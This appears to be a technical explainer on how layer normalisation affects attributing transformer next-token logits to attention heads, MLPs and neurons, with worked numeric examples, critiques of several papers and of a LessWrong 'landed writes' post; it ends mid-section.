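# Attributing Transformer Outputs to Components Before and After Normalisation

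## How component outputs become a next-token score

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Many parts of the network contribute to each prediction, and researchers often start explaining a prediction by measuring how much each part contributed, which they call attribution. The network adds the parts' outputs together, then rescales the sum before turning it into a prediction. This rescaling, called normalisation, complicates attribution, because a part's measured share can differ depending on whether an analyst measures it before the rescaling, after it, or by removing the part and seeing what changes.

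### From tokens to logits

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. This vector has a few hundred coordinates in small models and as many as tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention sublayer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers.

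An attention sublayer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. At a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, transforms the vectors at those positions with a learned matrix, and takes the weighted sum of the results. This is how information moves from one token's position to another's. Programmers usually concatenate the heads' results and multiply them by one large matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding up the resulting vectors.

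The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers that come out of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as the vector has coordinates. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that the second multiplication scales a fixed output vector for each neuron by that neuron's activation, so the MLP's output is a sum over neurons. An analyst can treat the MLP as one unit or as thousands, as long as the same vector isn't counted twice.

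Each sublayer adds its output to a running total at its position, the residual stream. In the most common design nothing else happens to the total on its way up, so at the last layer

final stream = embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs.

A "component" here is anything that adds a vector to this sum: the embedding, a head, an MLP or a single neuron. Researchers commonly say that components "write to" the stream and "read from" it. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) says that after-the-fact interpretability of transformers generally depends on being able to consider each component's vector separately.

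Researchers disagree about how much can be inferred from this sum. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* accepts that the final stream is a sum of component outputs, but denies that this helps researchers much. If someone adds a vector v to the stream halfway through the network, the final stream does not simply shift by v, because every later component receives a different input and computes a different output. The sum therefore describes one run exactly but does not predict what an altered run would produce. The note adds that a network without any residual stream is "linear" in the same trivial sense, with a weight of one on the last layer and zero on the others. The objection seems right, and it limits what any method built on the sum can show about causes.

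The last step is the score. Every token in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector, and the dot product of that vector with the final stream, after normalisation, is the token's logit. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

probability of token t = exp(logit of t) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary.

If every logit rises by the same amount, the probabilities don't change. Analysts therefore learn little from a single logit, and often compare the target token's logit with a rival token's. Chen and colleagues similarly subtract the vocabulary's average unembedding vector from the target's.

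Without normalisation, each component's share of a logit would be the dot product of its output with the unembedding vector. The shares would add up to the logit exactly, because a dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products. Ferrando and colleagues write out this decomposition, with no final normalisation in the formula. Elhage and colleagues ignore layer normalisation because treating it explicitly "adds a fair amount of complexity". This simplification is reasonable for toy models, but nearly all production models normalise.

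### What normalisation does to the sum

Designers put normalisation into networks to keep training stable. The older form is LayerNorm. For a vector x with d coordinates,

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β, with σ = √( mean of (xᵢ − μ)² + ε ).

Here μ is the average of the coordinates, and σ, the scale, is their standard deviation. The gain γ is a learned multiplier for each coordinate, β is a learned offset for each coordinate, and ⊙ stands for multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a cheaper version that skips the average:

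RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / σ, with σ = √( mean of xᵢ² + ε ).

When the coordinates average zero, LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same result apart from the offset. Zhang and Sennrich found that RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm.

Most steps of normalisation don't complicate attribution. Subtracting the mean, multiplying by the gain and adding the offset are the same operations whatever the text, and Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that an analyst can fold them into the weights of neighbouring layers. The division by σ can't be folded in this way, because σ differs for every vector. *LENS* (2026) writes both kinds of normalisation as a(x) ⊙ x + b(x), where the multiplier a(x) takes the place of an ordinary weight but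 depends on the entire vector.

For the vector (1, 1), the mean of the squares is 1, so σ is 1 and RMSNorm with a gain of 1 returns (1, 1). If the second coordinate changes to 7, the mean of the squares is 25, σ is 5, and the output is (0.2, 1.4). The first output coordinate falls to a fifth of its former value, although its input is unchanged.

For small changes there is an exact expression. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives the derivative of RMSNorm, leaving out the gain and ε. With y for the output, it comes to

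∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/σ) × (δᵢⱼ − yᵢyⱼ/d),

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are the same coordinate and 0 otherwise. With σ held fixed, only the δ term would remain, and each output coordinate would depend on its own input alone. The second term ties every coordinate to every other. For any single pair it is small, since d runs into the thousands, but a component usually writes to many coordinates at once and the terms accumulate. The formula implies that the direction of a component's output matters. A small vector pointing the same way as the existing stream raises σ, one pointing the opposite way lowers it, and one at right angles leaves it almost unchanged.

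A component can influence a token's logit by two routes. It adds something in the direction of the token's unembedding vector, and it changes the normalisation factor that divides every component's contribution. Baroni and colleagues observe that each component affects almost every component downstream of it through the second route.

The division also makes the absolute size of a component's output uninformative on its own. RMSNorm is invariant to rescaling, so if every component wrote a vector twice as long to the final stream, σ would double and, ignoring ε, the logits would not change. A head that writes a vector of length 50 may matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what else is in the stream.

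### Where the normalisation sits

Write F for a sublayer, either attention or an MLP, and Norm for LayerNorm or RMSNorm. Designers have placed the normalisation in three main spots:

- Post-norm: new x = Norm(x + F(x))
- Pre-norm: new x = x + F(Norm(x))
- Reordered norm: new x = x + Norm(F(x))

The original 2017 transformer was post-norm. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* that post-norm gives large expected gradients near the output at the start of training, which makes training unstable unless the learning rate starts very low and climbs slowly. In pre-norm models, the gradients are well behaved from the start. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) calls pre-norm the current standard. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) argues for reviving post-norm but agrees that pre-norm became the default, citing GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA. A pre-norm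 model needs one extra normalisation, which it applies to the sum of component outputs after the last layer, just before the unembedding produces the logits.

The placement of normalisation determines how many times a component's output is rescaled before it contributes to the score. In a pre-norm model, each sublayer normalises its own copy of the stream, and the stream itself stays a plain sum until the end. A post-norm model rescales the whole accumulated sum after every sublayer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of the post-norm chess network Leela, describes the result as a sequence of transformations that any intermediate vector must undergo before it reaches the output. Under reordered norm, the stream is again a plain sum, but of vectors the model has already normalised.

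Nothing limits the size of the plain sum in a pre-norm model. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained models of up to 3.2 billion parameters with different placements of normalisation and found that the variance of the stream stayed roughly constant with depth under post-norm but grew exponentially under pre-norm. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) reports that the length of the stream often increases by several orders of magnitude between the embedding and the last layers. A vector that dominates the stream in an early layer can therefore be a minor part of it by the final normalisation.

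Papers use different names for the same placement of normalisation. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes the open model OLMo 2, introduced the label "reordered norm" for normalising each sublayer's output instead of its input. Kim and colleagues group OLMo 2 with Gemma 2, which normalises both input and output, and call both "Peri-LN". Srivastava and Kanan classify OLMo 2 as "Post-Norm", but explain in a footnote that it normalises before the addition, whereas the original post-norm transformer normalises after it. When applying an attribution method, a model's formula is therefore a more reliable guide than its label.

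"Pre-norm" is more confusing, because people use it both for an architecture and for a vector measured before normalisation. In a single appendix passage, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) calls Llama 3.1 "pre-norm", meaning its architecture, and refers to a "pre-norm component write" in OLMo, meaning a vector before normalisation. OLMo is not a pre-norm model. The architecture is fixed before training, but in any of the three designs the analyst can choose to measure a component's vector before or after a normalisation. It is safer to use "pre-norm" only for the architecture and to call the vector a component computes, before any normalisation, its raw output.

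Some recent models have several parallel residual streams per position instead of a single running sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes one such model. Each sublayer receives a weighted combination of the streams and distributes its output back across them, while another matrix, which partly depends on the input, mixes the streams with one another at every step. A component's output remains in the streams, but later layers blend it repeatedly. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), which studies this kind of model, remarks that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly.

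### A four-coordinate example

A residual stream with four coordinates is enough to show where the measures disagree. The example uses the last position of a pre-norm model whose final normalisation is RMSNorm, with all gains set to 1 and ε ignored. One attention head, A, writes (3, 0, 0, 0), and one neuron, N, writes (0, 0, 0, 4). All the remaining components, including the embedding, are grouped as E and together write (1, 2, 0, 0).

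| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remaining components E | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Final stream | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| After division by σ | 1.333 | 0.667 | 0 | 1.333 |

The squares of the final stream's entries are 16, 4, 0 and 16. Their mean is 9, so σ is 3.

If the target token has the unembedding vector (1, 0, 0, 0), its logit is the first coordinate of the normalised stream, 1.333. Another token, with the vector (0, 1, 0, 0), has a logit of 0.667. If these two were the whole vocabulary, softmax would give the target a probability of about 66%.

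Neuron N writes only to coordinate 4, where both tokens' unembedding vectors are zero, yet it supplies 16 of the 36 units that determine σ. Coordinate 1 supplies another 16, which do not split neatly between A and E. Alone, A's 3 would give 3² = 9 and E's 1 would give 1² = 1. The other 6 come from the cross term, 2 × 3 × 1, which is positive because A and E have the same sign on that coordinate.

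Without the division, the target's logit would have been 4, with 3 clearly due to A and 1 to E. The actual logit was 1.333, and it is less clear how much of that is due to A.

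## Raw outputs and contributions rescaled by the final normalisation

The simplest measure of a component's share leaves the normalisation out. The analyst takes the vector c that the component wrote and computes its dot product with the target token's unembedding vector w:

raw measure = c · w.

In the four-coordinate example, the raw measures add up to 4 but the logit is 1.333, so the raw measure isn't in logit units. To get logit units, the analyst has to rescale each component's vector by the final normalisation.

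### Splitting the logit exactly

An RMSNorm model computes a token's logit from the final stream x as

logit = (γ ⊙ x / σ) · w.

The stream x is the sum of the component outputs. Multiplying by the gain, dividing by a number and taking a dot product all distribute over a sum: doing them to the whole stream gives the same result as doing them to each component's output and adding up. Calculating σ is the exception, because it involves squaring the coordinates of the whole stream. But once the model has run, σ is just a number, and the analyst can use that same number for every component. This gives the normalised contribution:

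normalised contribution of c = (γ ⊙ c / σ) · w.

These contributions add up exactly to the logit. In the example the gains are all 1 and σ is 3, so A contributes 1.0, E contributes 0.333 and N contributes 0, for a total of 1.333.

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and adds an offset β. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so each component's vector simply loses its own average, written c̄ here:

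logit = sum over components of (γ ⊙ (c − c̄) / σ) · w + β · w.

The last term belongs to no component, and its value for a given token does not depend on the text. The analyst should list it separately.

Centring can give a nonzero contribution to a component whose raw measure is zero. If the example model used LayerNorm, the mean of the final stream (4, 2, 0, 4) would be 2.5 and σ would be about 1.658. A would then contribute 1.357, E 0.151 and N −0.603, for a logit of 0.905. N writes nothing to the coordinate that the target token reads, so its raw measure is zero. But the 4 it writes elsewhere raises the mean, which LayerNorm subtracts from every coordinate.

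Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, call the use of a fixed σ an approximation. For a run that has already happened, nothing about it is approximate. It becomes an approximation when someone uses the contribution to predict what would happen if the component's output changed, because σ would then change too. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, separate the two effects. Leaving out the gain, if the stream is x in one run and x′ in another, with scales σ and σ′, then

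x/σ − x′/σ′ = (x − x′)/σ + x′ × (1/σ − 1/σ′).

The first term is the change in the stream at the old scale. The second term comes entirely from the change of scale, so a calculation that holds σ fixed omits it.

### From the logit lens to direct logit attribution

Researchers usually call this calculation direct logit attribution. It is "direct" because it counts what a component's own vector adds to the final sum, but not the component's influence on later components. The idea grew out of the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*.

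The logit lens takes the residual stream partway through the network and applies the final readout to it, as if the model had stopped there. In a 48-layer version of GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the early layers often gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the model often had a reasonable guess at the next token, which later layers refined. One exception was a text that repeated a phrase ending in "plasma", where the correct continuation became the top guess only in the very last layers.

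The plots in the post show the stream after LayerNorm divides by σ but before it applies its learned gain γ and offset. The readout also works better in some models than in others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. The paper's tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer, gave interpretable predictions at earlier layers.

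Subtracting one logit lens reading from the next doesn't recover the individual terms that direct logit attribution measures, because the lens divides each running total by its own σ. If the components grouped as E in the RMSNorm example write first, then A, then N, the lens reading for the target starts at 0.894, rises to 1.789 after A, and falls to 1.333 after N. These changes attribute 0.894 to A instead of 1.0, and −0.456 to N, although N's normalised contribution is zero. Both sets of numbers add up to the logit. The lens is a sensible way to see what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer, but it doesn't measure how much each component contributed to the final sum.

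In 2021 nostalgebraist published a notebook that examined the attention and MLP sublayers separately. Later papers generally credit direct logit attribution to the framework that Elhage and colleagues published the same year. That framework set layer normalisation aside, as do many later explanations. In *Direct logit attribution*, Wendler (2024) splits the logits into W·a and W·R(a), where W is the unembedding matrix, a is one head's output and R is everything the rest of the network computes afterwards. Wendler omits layer normalisation "for the sake of simplicity". The formula is fine for introducing the idea of a direct effect, but it gives a number in the wrong units for any model that normalises.

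Several papers from 2026 restore σ and γ to the calculation. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied why a model sometimes uses a word it has been told to avoid. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one natural answer each and told it not to use that answer. To find which layers were responsible, Rana multiplied each sublayer's output by γ, divided it by the root mean square of the final stream, and took the dot product with the forbidden word's unembedding vector. Among prompts where the model gave the word a probability of at least 80% without the ban, the last layer's MLP contributed 9.7 logits to the forbidden word when the model avoided it and 12.4 when the model used it. The last layer's attention contributed −1.2 and −0.8 respectively. Without the ban, the contributions were nearly identical in the two groups of prompts.

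Bruijns and colleagues used the method on two-layer transformers that they had trained to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt. In models where one task had dominated early training, the second layer's attention contributed mostly to copying the first symbol and its MLP mostly to copying the last. Removing that attention sublayer's input-dependent output cut accuracy to about 2% for copying the first symbol but left it at 99% for copying the last, consistent with the attribution. Their printed formula divides by the standard deviation and includes γ, but omits the centring and the offset, which is probably why they say the contributions only approximately reconstruct the logit. With both terms included, a LayerNorm decomposition is exact apart from rounding.

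Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested the sum directly. They had models of three to four billion parameters sort sentences into two classes with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", using a few labelled examples. For each prompt, they added up the normalised contributions of the embedding, every head and every MLP to the difference between the two labels' logits, and compared the total with the model's actual difference. The average error was 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B. A nat is the unit of log-probability for natural logarithms, so a difference of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. They ran the models in a 16-bit number format, and rounding seems the most likely source of the error.

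Because the rescaled contributions add up to the output, Gao and Gao could compare each component's contribution with the size of the model's preference, which raw measures don't allow. On prompts with twelve examples, Qwen3-4B preferred the correct label by 0.68 nats. Attention in layers 30 to 35 contributed 0.66 of this, attention in layers 21 to 29 contributed 0.14, and the late MLPs reduced it by 0.11. No head contributed more than 0.2 nats, so a preference of 1.3 nats must involve at least seven heads if it comes from the heads' direct contributions.

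### When the raw measure misleads

At a single position in an RMSNorm model, σ is the same for every component. If the gains are also equal, normalisation divides every raw measure by the same number, so the ranking and the shares don't change. Head A contributes 3 of the 4 raw units and 1.0 of the 1.333 logits, which is 75% in both cases. An analyst who only wants to know which head contributed most to one prediction can therefore skip the division.

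In a similar case, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) use attribution in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* to make models follow the deployer's system prompt when it conflicts with the user's message. Their derivation ignores layer normalisation. For each attention head, they compute how much the system prompt and the user's message each contribute, through that head, to the first token of the answer. Where the user's message contributes more by over a set margin, they scale up the vectors the head reads from the system prompt and scale down those it reads from the user's message. On one set of conflicting instructions, this raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt from 6.8% to 83.5%.

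Both sides of that comparison have the same σ, so omitting it can't change which is larger. Omitting it does affect the margin, since a fixed raw margin amounts to fewer logits when σ is large. Omitting the gains γ may change which side is larger, because the two pieces of text can lead a head to write to different coordinates, and γ may enlarge some and shrink others.

Unequal gains can reverse the ranking of two heads even at one position. Suppose a token's unembedding vector has a 1 in each of two coordinates, where the gains are 0.2 and 2. One head writes 3 to the first coordinate and another writes 1 to the second, so their raw measures are 3 and 1. Multiplying by the gains changes these to 0.6 and 2, and dividing both by σ leaves the second head ahead. The gains can also change a contribution's sign. A head that writes 3 to the first coordinate and −1 to the second has a raw measure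 of 2, but multiplying by the gains gives 0.6 − 2 = −1.4, so the head lowers the logit. How much this matters depends on how uneven the model's gains are, which can be checked from its weights.

This is a problem for one claim in Gema, Alex and Minervini's *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026). They looked for attention heads that find an answer in a long text when the answer requires interpretation, such as connecting a question about a place with a person who lives near a landmark. They score each head by the raw dot product between its output and the answer token's unembedding vector. They then subtract a length-adjusted score for the rest of the text from the part of the score that comes from the relevant passage. They acknowledge that this omits a factor of γ/σ, but say the omission does not change rankings within a step (the generation of one token).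 That is true of σ, but it is true of γ only if the gains are equal or happen not to affect the order.

Comparing raw measures between positions or prompts has a further problem, because σ varies. Suppose that on another prompt, A and E write the same vectors as before but N writes about 11.1 instead of 4. The mean of the squares rises from 9 to 36, so σ doubles from 3 to 6. A's raw measure is still 3, but A now contributes 0.5 to the logit instead of 1.0.

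A computed the same vector on both prompts, and raw outputs are the right measure for checking whether a head behaved the same way. Measuring how much A added to each prediction requires the normalised contribution. The example also shows that normalised contributions can differ between prompts even when the raw outputs are the same. When Gao and Gao compared prompts with class-flipped versions, the contribution of attention in layers 30 to 35 changed by −1.12 nats, out of a total change of −1.33. A change like this can come from different outputs, a different σ or both, and comparing the raw outputs on the two prompts would separate these causes.

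Averaging raw measures over prompts can also put heads in the wrong order. In an example with gains of 1, σ is 3 on the first prompt and 6 on the second. Head P has raw measures of 3 and 0 on these prompts, and head Q has 0 and 4. Q has the higher raw average, 2 against 1.5, but in logits P averages 0.5 and Q only 0.33. Gema and colleagues average raw measures over every correct answer token in every trial that passes a correctness filter, so their scores give extra weight to steps where the stream is large.

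Their ranking, based on the raw measure, still found a group of important heads in Qwen3-8B. Disabling the 50 top-scoring heads reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers, measured by ROUGE-L, from 0.401 to zero. Disabling the 50 heads picked by the best earlier method, which was based on attention, reduced it to 0.292. The experiments don't test whether restoring σ and γ would produce a better ranking.

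The results were worse in a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, where disabling the 20 heads with the highest raw scores left the overlap at 0.369, while a ranking that used only attention brought it down to 0.118. Gema and colleagues replaced the raw readout with a tuned lens, which closed much of the gap when they disabled many heads but made the choice of the first few heads worse. This doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation, because the tuned lens also corrects for what later layers usually do. It also learns only one fixed map per layer, which can absorb the gains and a typical value of σ but not the variation in σ from one token to the next. Scores under the two readouts differed in size by about a factor of a hundred, which shows that the absolute size of such a score means little without a check against the logit.

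### Folding in the gain, and using the right σ

The gain can be dealt with once for the whole model. Multiplying a component's output by γ and then taking the dot product with w gives the same number as multiplying w by γ first:

(γ ⊙ c) · w = c · (γ ⊙ w).

The analyst can therefore fold the gain into the unembedding by replacing every w with γ ⊙ w, as Gao and Gao do. In the example with unequal gains, the folded vector has 0.2 and 2 in the two relevant coordinates, and the two heads score 0.6 and 2. For LayerNorm, subtracting each folded vector's average from it also handles the centring. The only remaining step is to divide by σ at each position. Within a single position, the dot products of the raw outputs with the folded vector rank components correctly.

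After folding, the analyst has to set the model's final gain to 1, or the calculation applies it twice. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so the analyst must fold the gain into a separate copy used only for the output. Otherwise, folding also changes the input embeddings.

A more serious error is to apply the whole normalisation to each component's output separately, which divides each output by its own σ and so makes every component the same size. Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, describe doing this with a three-layer transformer they trained to continue numerical sequences. They measured each head by applying the final layer normalisation to its output, multiplying by the unembedding matrix and comparing the result with the correct next vector.

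With RMSNorm and gains of 1, the result equals √d × |w| × the cosine of the angle between c and w, where d is the number of coordinates and |w| is the length of w. It does not depend on the length of c. In the four-coordinate example, A would score 2.0. If A had written 0.003 instead of 3, it would still score 2.0, although its real contribution would be close to zero. The table compares the measures for the original example, again assuming that E writes first and N last.

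| | Raw measure | Normalised contribution | Change in logit lens reading | Output divided by its own σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3 | 1.000 | 0.894 | 2.000 |
| Remaining components E | 1 | 0.333 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| Neuron N | 0 | 0 | −0.456 | 0 |
| Sum | 4 | 1.333 | 1.333 | 2.894 |

Bhargav and Gu found that heads in the first of the three layers pushed towards the correct answer and heads in the last layer pushed away from it. They suggested that the first layer overestimates the next vector and the last layer corrects the excess. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change a sign, so if centring and offsets play no part, the directions of these pushes should be correct despite the error. But the hypothesis also depends on the sizes of the pushes, which this measure can't show.

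Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, avoid the mistake explicitly. They use attribution to highlight the parts of an image that influence a vision-language model's answer, and leave normalisation out of the main derivation. In an appendix they apply RMSNorm to each part's contribution, but specify that the scale has to come from the final representation. (The RMSNorm formula printed there divides by σ² + ε without taking the square root, so anyone implementing the method should use the standard definition.)

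Comparing the sum of the contributions with the model's logit catches most of these errors, because a missing gain, a gain applied twice, an omitted component or the wrong σ normally makes the two disagree. Rana runs this check with every experiment, in 32-bit precision so that rounding doesn't hide a mistake. But the changes in the logit lens readings in the table also sum to the logit. A correct total therefore shows that the arithmetic is consistent, but the analyst still has to decide which way of dividing the total answers the question.

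### Choosing which logit to explain

Even an exact decomposition can answer the wrong question if the target is a single token's logit, because a rise shared by every token doesn't change the prediction. The log-probability doesn't have this defect, but it can't be split among components in the same way. Chlenski and colleagues write it as

log-probability of token t = logit of t − C,

where C is the logarithm of the total that softmax divides by. C depends on every logit in the vocabulary through exponentials, so it doesn't separate into one term per component. When the analyst subtracts one token's log-probability from another's, however, C cancels and only the difference between the two logits remains. That difference is a dot product with the normalised stream, so it splits exactly:

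contribution of c to the difference = (γ ⊙ c / σ) · (w of the target − w of the rival).

With LayerNorm, the component's average is again subtracted, and the offset is again a separate term. Chlenski and colleagues chose this quantity partly because it is available for closed models if the developer's API returns the log-probabilities of both tokens.

In the RMSNorm example, the rival token's unembedding vector was (0, 1, 0, 0), so the difference vector is (1, −1, 0, 0). A contributes 1.0 to the difference, as it did to the target's logit. E wrote 1 to the target's coordinate and 2 to the rival's, so it contributes (1 − 2)/3 = −0.333. The total is 0.667, which corresponds to the 66% probability calculated earlier. An analyst looking only at the target's logit would credit E with helping, but E raises the rival's logit more and so makes the target less likely to beat its rival.

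The choice of rival token determines which part of the model's behaviour the attribution explains. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, whose main equations leave out the final normalisation. When GPT-2 Small continued "A report about the Impressionists", it gave "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a logit difference of 3.1. Almost everything that makes a verb likely at this point applies to both words and cancels. The remaining difference mostly reflects whether the subject is singular, and their method traced it to the word "report". Comparing "has" with "was" would instead have picked out whatever makes the present tense more likely than the past.

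Rana's MLP contributions of 9.7 and 12.4 logits are for the forbidden word alone. If the last MLP also raised the logits of the alternatives by similar amounts, its net effect in favour of the forbidden word would be much smaller. Repeating the analysis against the model's most likely permitted answer would show whether this is the case. Bruijns and colleagues also attribute only the correct token's logit, although their copying task has an obvious alternative to compare it with, since the wrong task's answer is always the symbol at the other end of the string.

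Many predictions have no single natural alternative to compare the target with. A reasonable fallback is to subtract the vocabulary's average unembedding vector from the target's, as Chen and colleagues do. This removes anything that raises all the logits equally, and is the same as averaging the target's logit difference from every token in the vocabulary. But almost none of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are plausible at any point in a text. A component that promotes verbs in general would score highly for "has", because most tokens aren't verbs, even if it did nothing to favour "has" over "have".

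## The "landed writes" proposal and normalisation at every layer

Besides the final normalisation, a pre-norm model normalises the stream before every attention sublayer and every MLP, each time with a separate σ and separate gains. *The AI Safety Puzzle Everyone Avoids: How To Measure Impact, Not Intent*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong by the user Patrick0d on 22 July 2025, proposed that attribution should take these intermediate rescalings into account. The post treats a component's raw output as its intent and the rescaled output as its impact. The argument contains a useful observation and a mistake that is easy to make. It seems to have had little scrutiny, since the forum's listing shows six points and no comments.

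### What the post proposes

Patrick0d calls a component's raw output a "write", and defines the "landed write" at coordinate i as

landedᵢ = (writeᵢ / σ) × γᵢ.

The post's toy example concerns one coordinate in layer 17. Neurons A, B and C write 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to it, for a total of 1.0, and a fourth neuron writes nothing. The stream's σ is 0.05 and the coordinate's gain is 0.2, so the writes are scaled by 0.2 / 0.05 = 4 and land as 2.0, 1.2 and 0.8. Patrick0d argues that traditional attribution would credit Neuron A with 0.5, but the number that matters is 2.0.

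Neuron A supplies half of the total either way, because all writes to one coordinate share the same σ and γ. Landed writes can lead to different conclusions only when an analyst compares coordinates, positions or layers, and the post's main evidence is about layers.

In Mistral 7B, Patrick0d measured an average scaling factor of 176 at layer 2 and 5.8 at layer 31. A write of 0.001 would become 0.176 at layer 2 and 0.0058 at layer 31, which the post describes as a 30× difference in impact. The early layers of Llama models had factors of only 10 to 16, and some late layers had factors as low as 0.55. Overall, 98.8% of writes were amplified more than twofold and 81.2% more than tenfold. Patrick0d also found that a logit often relied on 11 to 90 coordinates out of thousands, and that each coordinate's factor varied little between prompts. The post doesn't give the number of prompts behind these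 figures.

Patrick0d calls the method "causally naive" because it records which writes add up to a logit but not why a component made them. An implementation note at the end adds a more damaging qualification. In models like Llama 3.1 8B, each sublayer computes its update from a temporary normalised copy of the stream, then adds that update to the unnormalised stream. Patrick0d calls this "tricky" but maintains that the core points stand.

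### Each sublayer rescales its own copy

The note describes the architecture correctly, but most of the argument fails because of that architecture. In the pre-norm formula, new x = x + F(Norm(x)), only F receives the rescaled vector, and the model adds F's output to the stream without rescaling either. Some architectures normalise a sublayer's output before adding it, but Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 don't. The toy example gives Neuron A's output to the residual stream as 2.0, but the neuron adds 0.5. The 2.0 would be its share of a later sublayer's input.

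A write therefore has as many landed values as it has readers. Mistral 7B has 32 layers, numbered from 0. When the attention sublayer in layer 2 writes a vector, the MLP in the same layer, the 58 sublayers above and the final readout all read it, so the write is rescaled separately for each of its 60 readers. The last MLP's output has a single reader, the final normalisation.

The four-coordinate example shows how much the choice of reader matters. E writes (1, 2, 0, 0), then head A writes 3 to the first coordinate, and then N writes 4 to the last. Suppose N is in a later layer than A.

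| Normalisation | Stream at that point | σ | A's write of 3 after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| At A's own input, before A writes | (1, 2, 0, 0) | 1.118 | 2.683 |
| At N's input | (4, 2, 0, 0) | 2.236 | 1.342 |
| At the final readout | (4, 2, 0, 4) | 3 | 1.000 |

The post's pseudocode seems to compute the value in the top row. For each layer's writes, it takes σ and γ from "norm1" in the same layer. By the usual naming convention, norm1 normalises the input to attention, so the model computes it before that layer has written anything. On that reading, A's landed write is 2.683, which is about twice the target's entire logit and is not a value that any part of the model receives.

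### The thirtyfold difference

Only the final normalisation lies on the direct path from a component to the logits. This normalisation multiplies every component's output by the same γ/σ, whatever the layer (*Diversity of Transformer Layers*, 2025). If layers 2 and 31 each write 0.001 to the same coordinate, their direct contributions to any given logit are equal. In the example, Head A contributes 1.0 to the target's logit whether it is near the bottom or the top of the network.

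An early write can also affect the logits indirectly, by changing what later components compute. A write of 0.001 in layer 2 may well matter more than one of the same size in layer 31. How much more depends on what the later weights do with the write, which the scaling factor at layer 2 doesn't measure.

Comparing writes of equal size is misleading in any case, because the residual stream grows with depth. The post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that the stream's length grew by about 4.5% per layer on average in GPT2-XL, and that some of the model's weights also grew exponentially with depth. Its preferred explanation is that LayerNorm makes an existing feature hard to cancel but easy to overshadow with a slightly larger new one. If later components write longer vectors, the small normalisation factors in late layers apply to large writes, so a write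 of 0.001 might be ordinary in layer 2 but negligible in layer 31.

The gains also vary with depth. Srivastava and Kanan found that, across 16 language models, about 99% of the gains' dimensions followed a shared trajectory from layer to layer. The post's factor is γ divided by σ, so a difference in the factor between two layers can come from either γ or σ.

Averaging over a layer also hides large differences between positions. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) gives the length of the stream at the first position, which holds a special token marking the start of the text. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, that token's embedding has a length of 0.14, and the stream's length there peaks at 265 in the middle of the network. The stream has 4,096 coordinates, so σ is its length divided by 64. If we ignore γ and ε, the scaling factor at this position falls from about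 457 to 0.24. The peak is around 14 times the typical length at later positions in the same layer, so the first token's factor there is about a fourteenth of the typical factor at those positions. This is compatible with Patrick0d's finding that factors are stable across prompts, because the first position can't attend to later tokens and its stream is therefore identical in every prompt that begins with the same marker.

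### Amplified compared with what?

A large scaling factor means only that the stream is small at that point. With gains of 1, RMSNorm returns a vector whose root mean square is 1, whatever the magnitude of its input.

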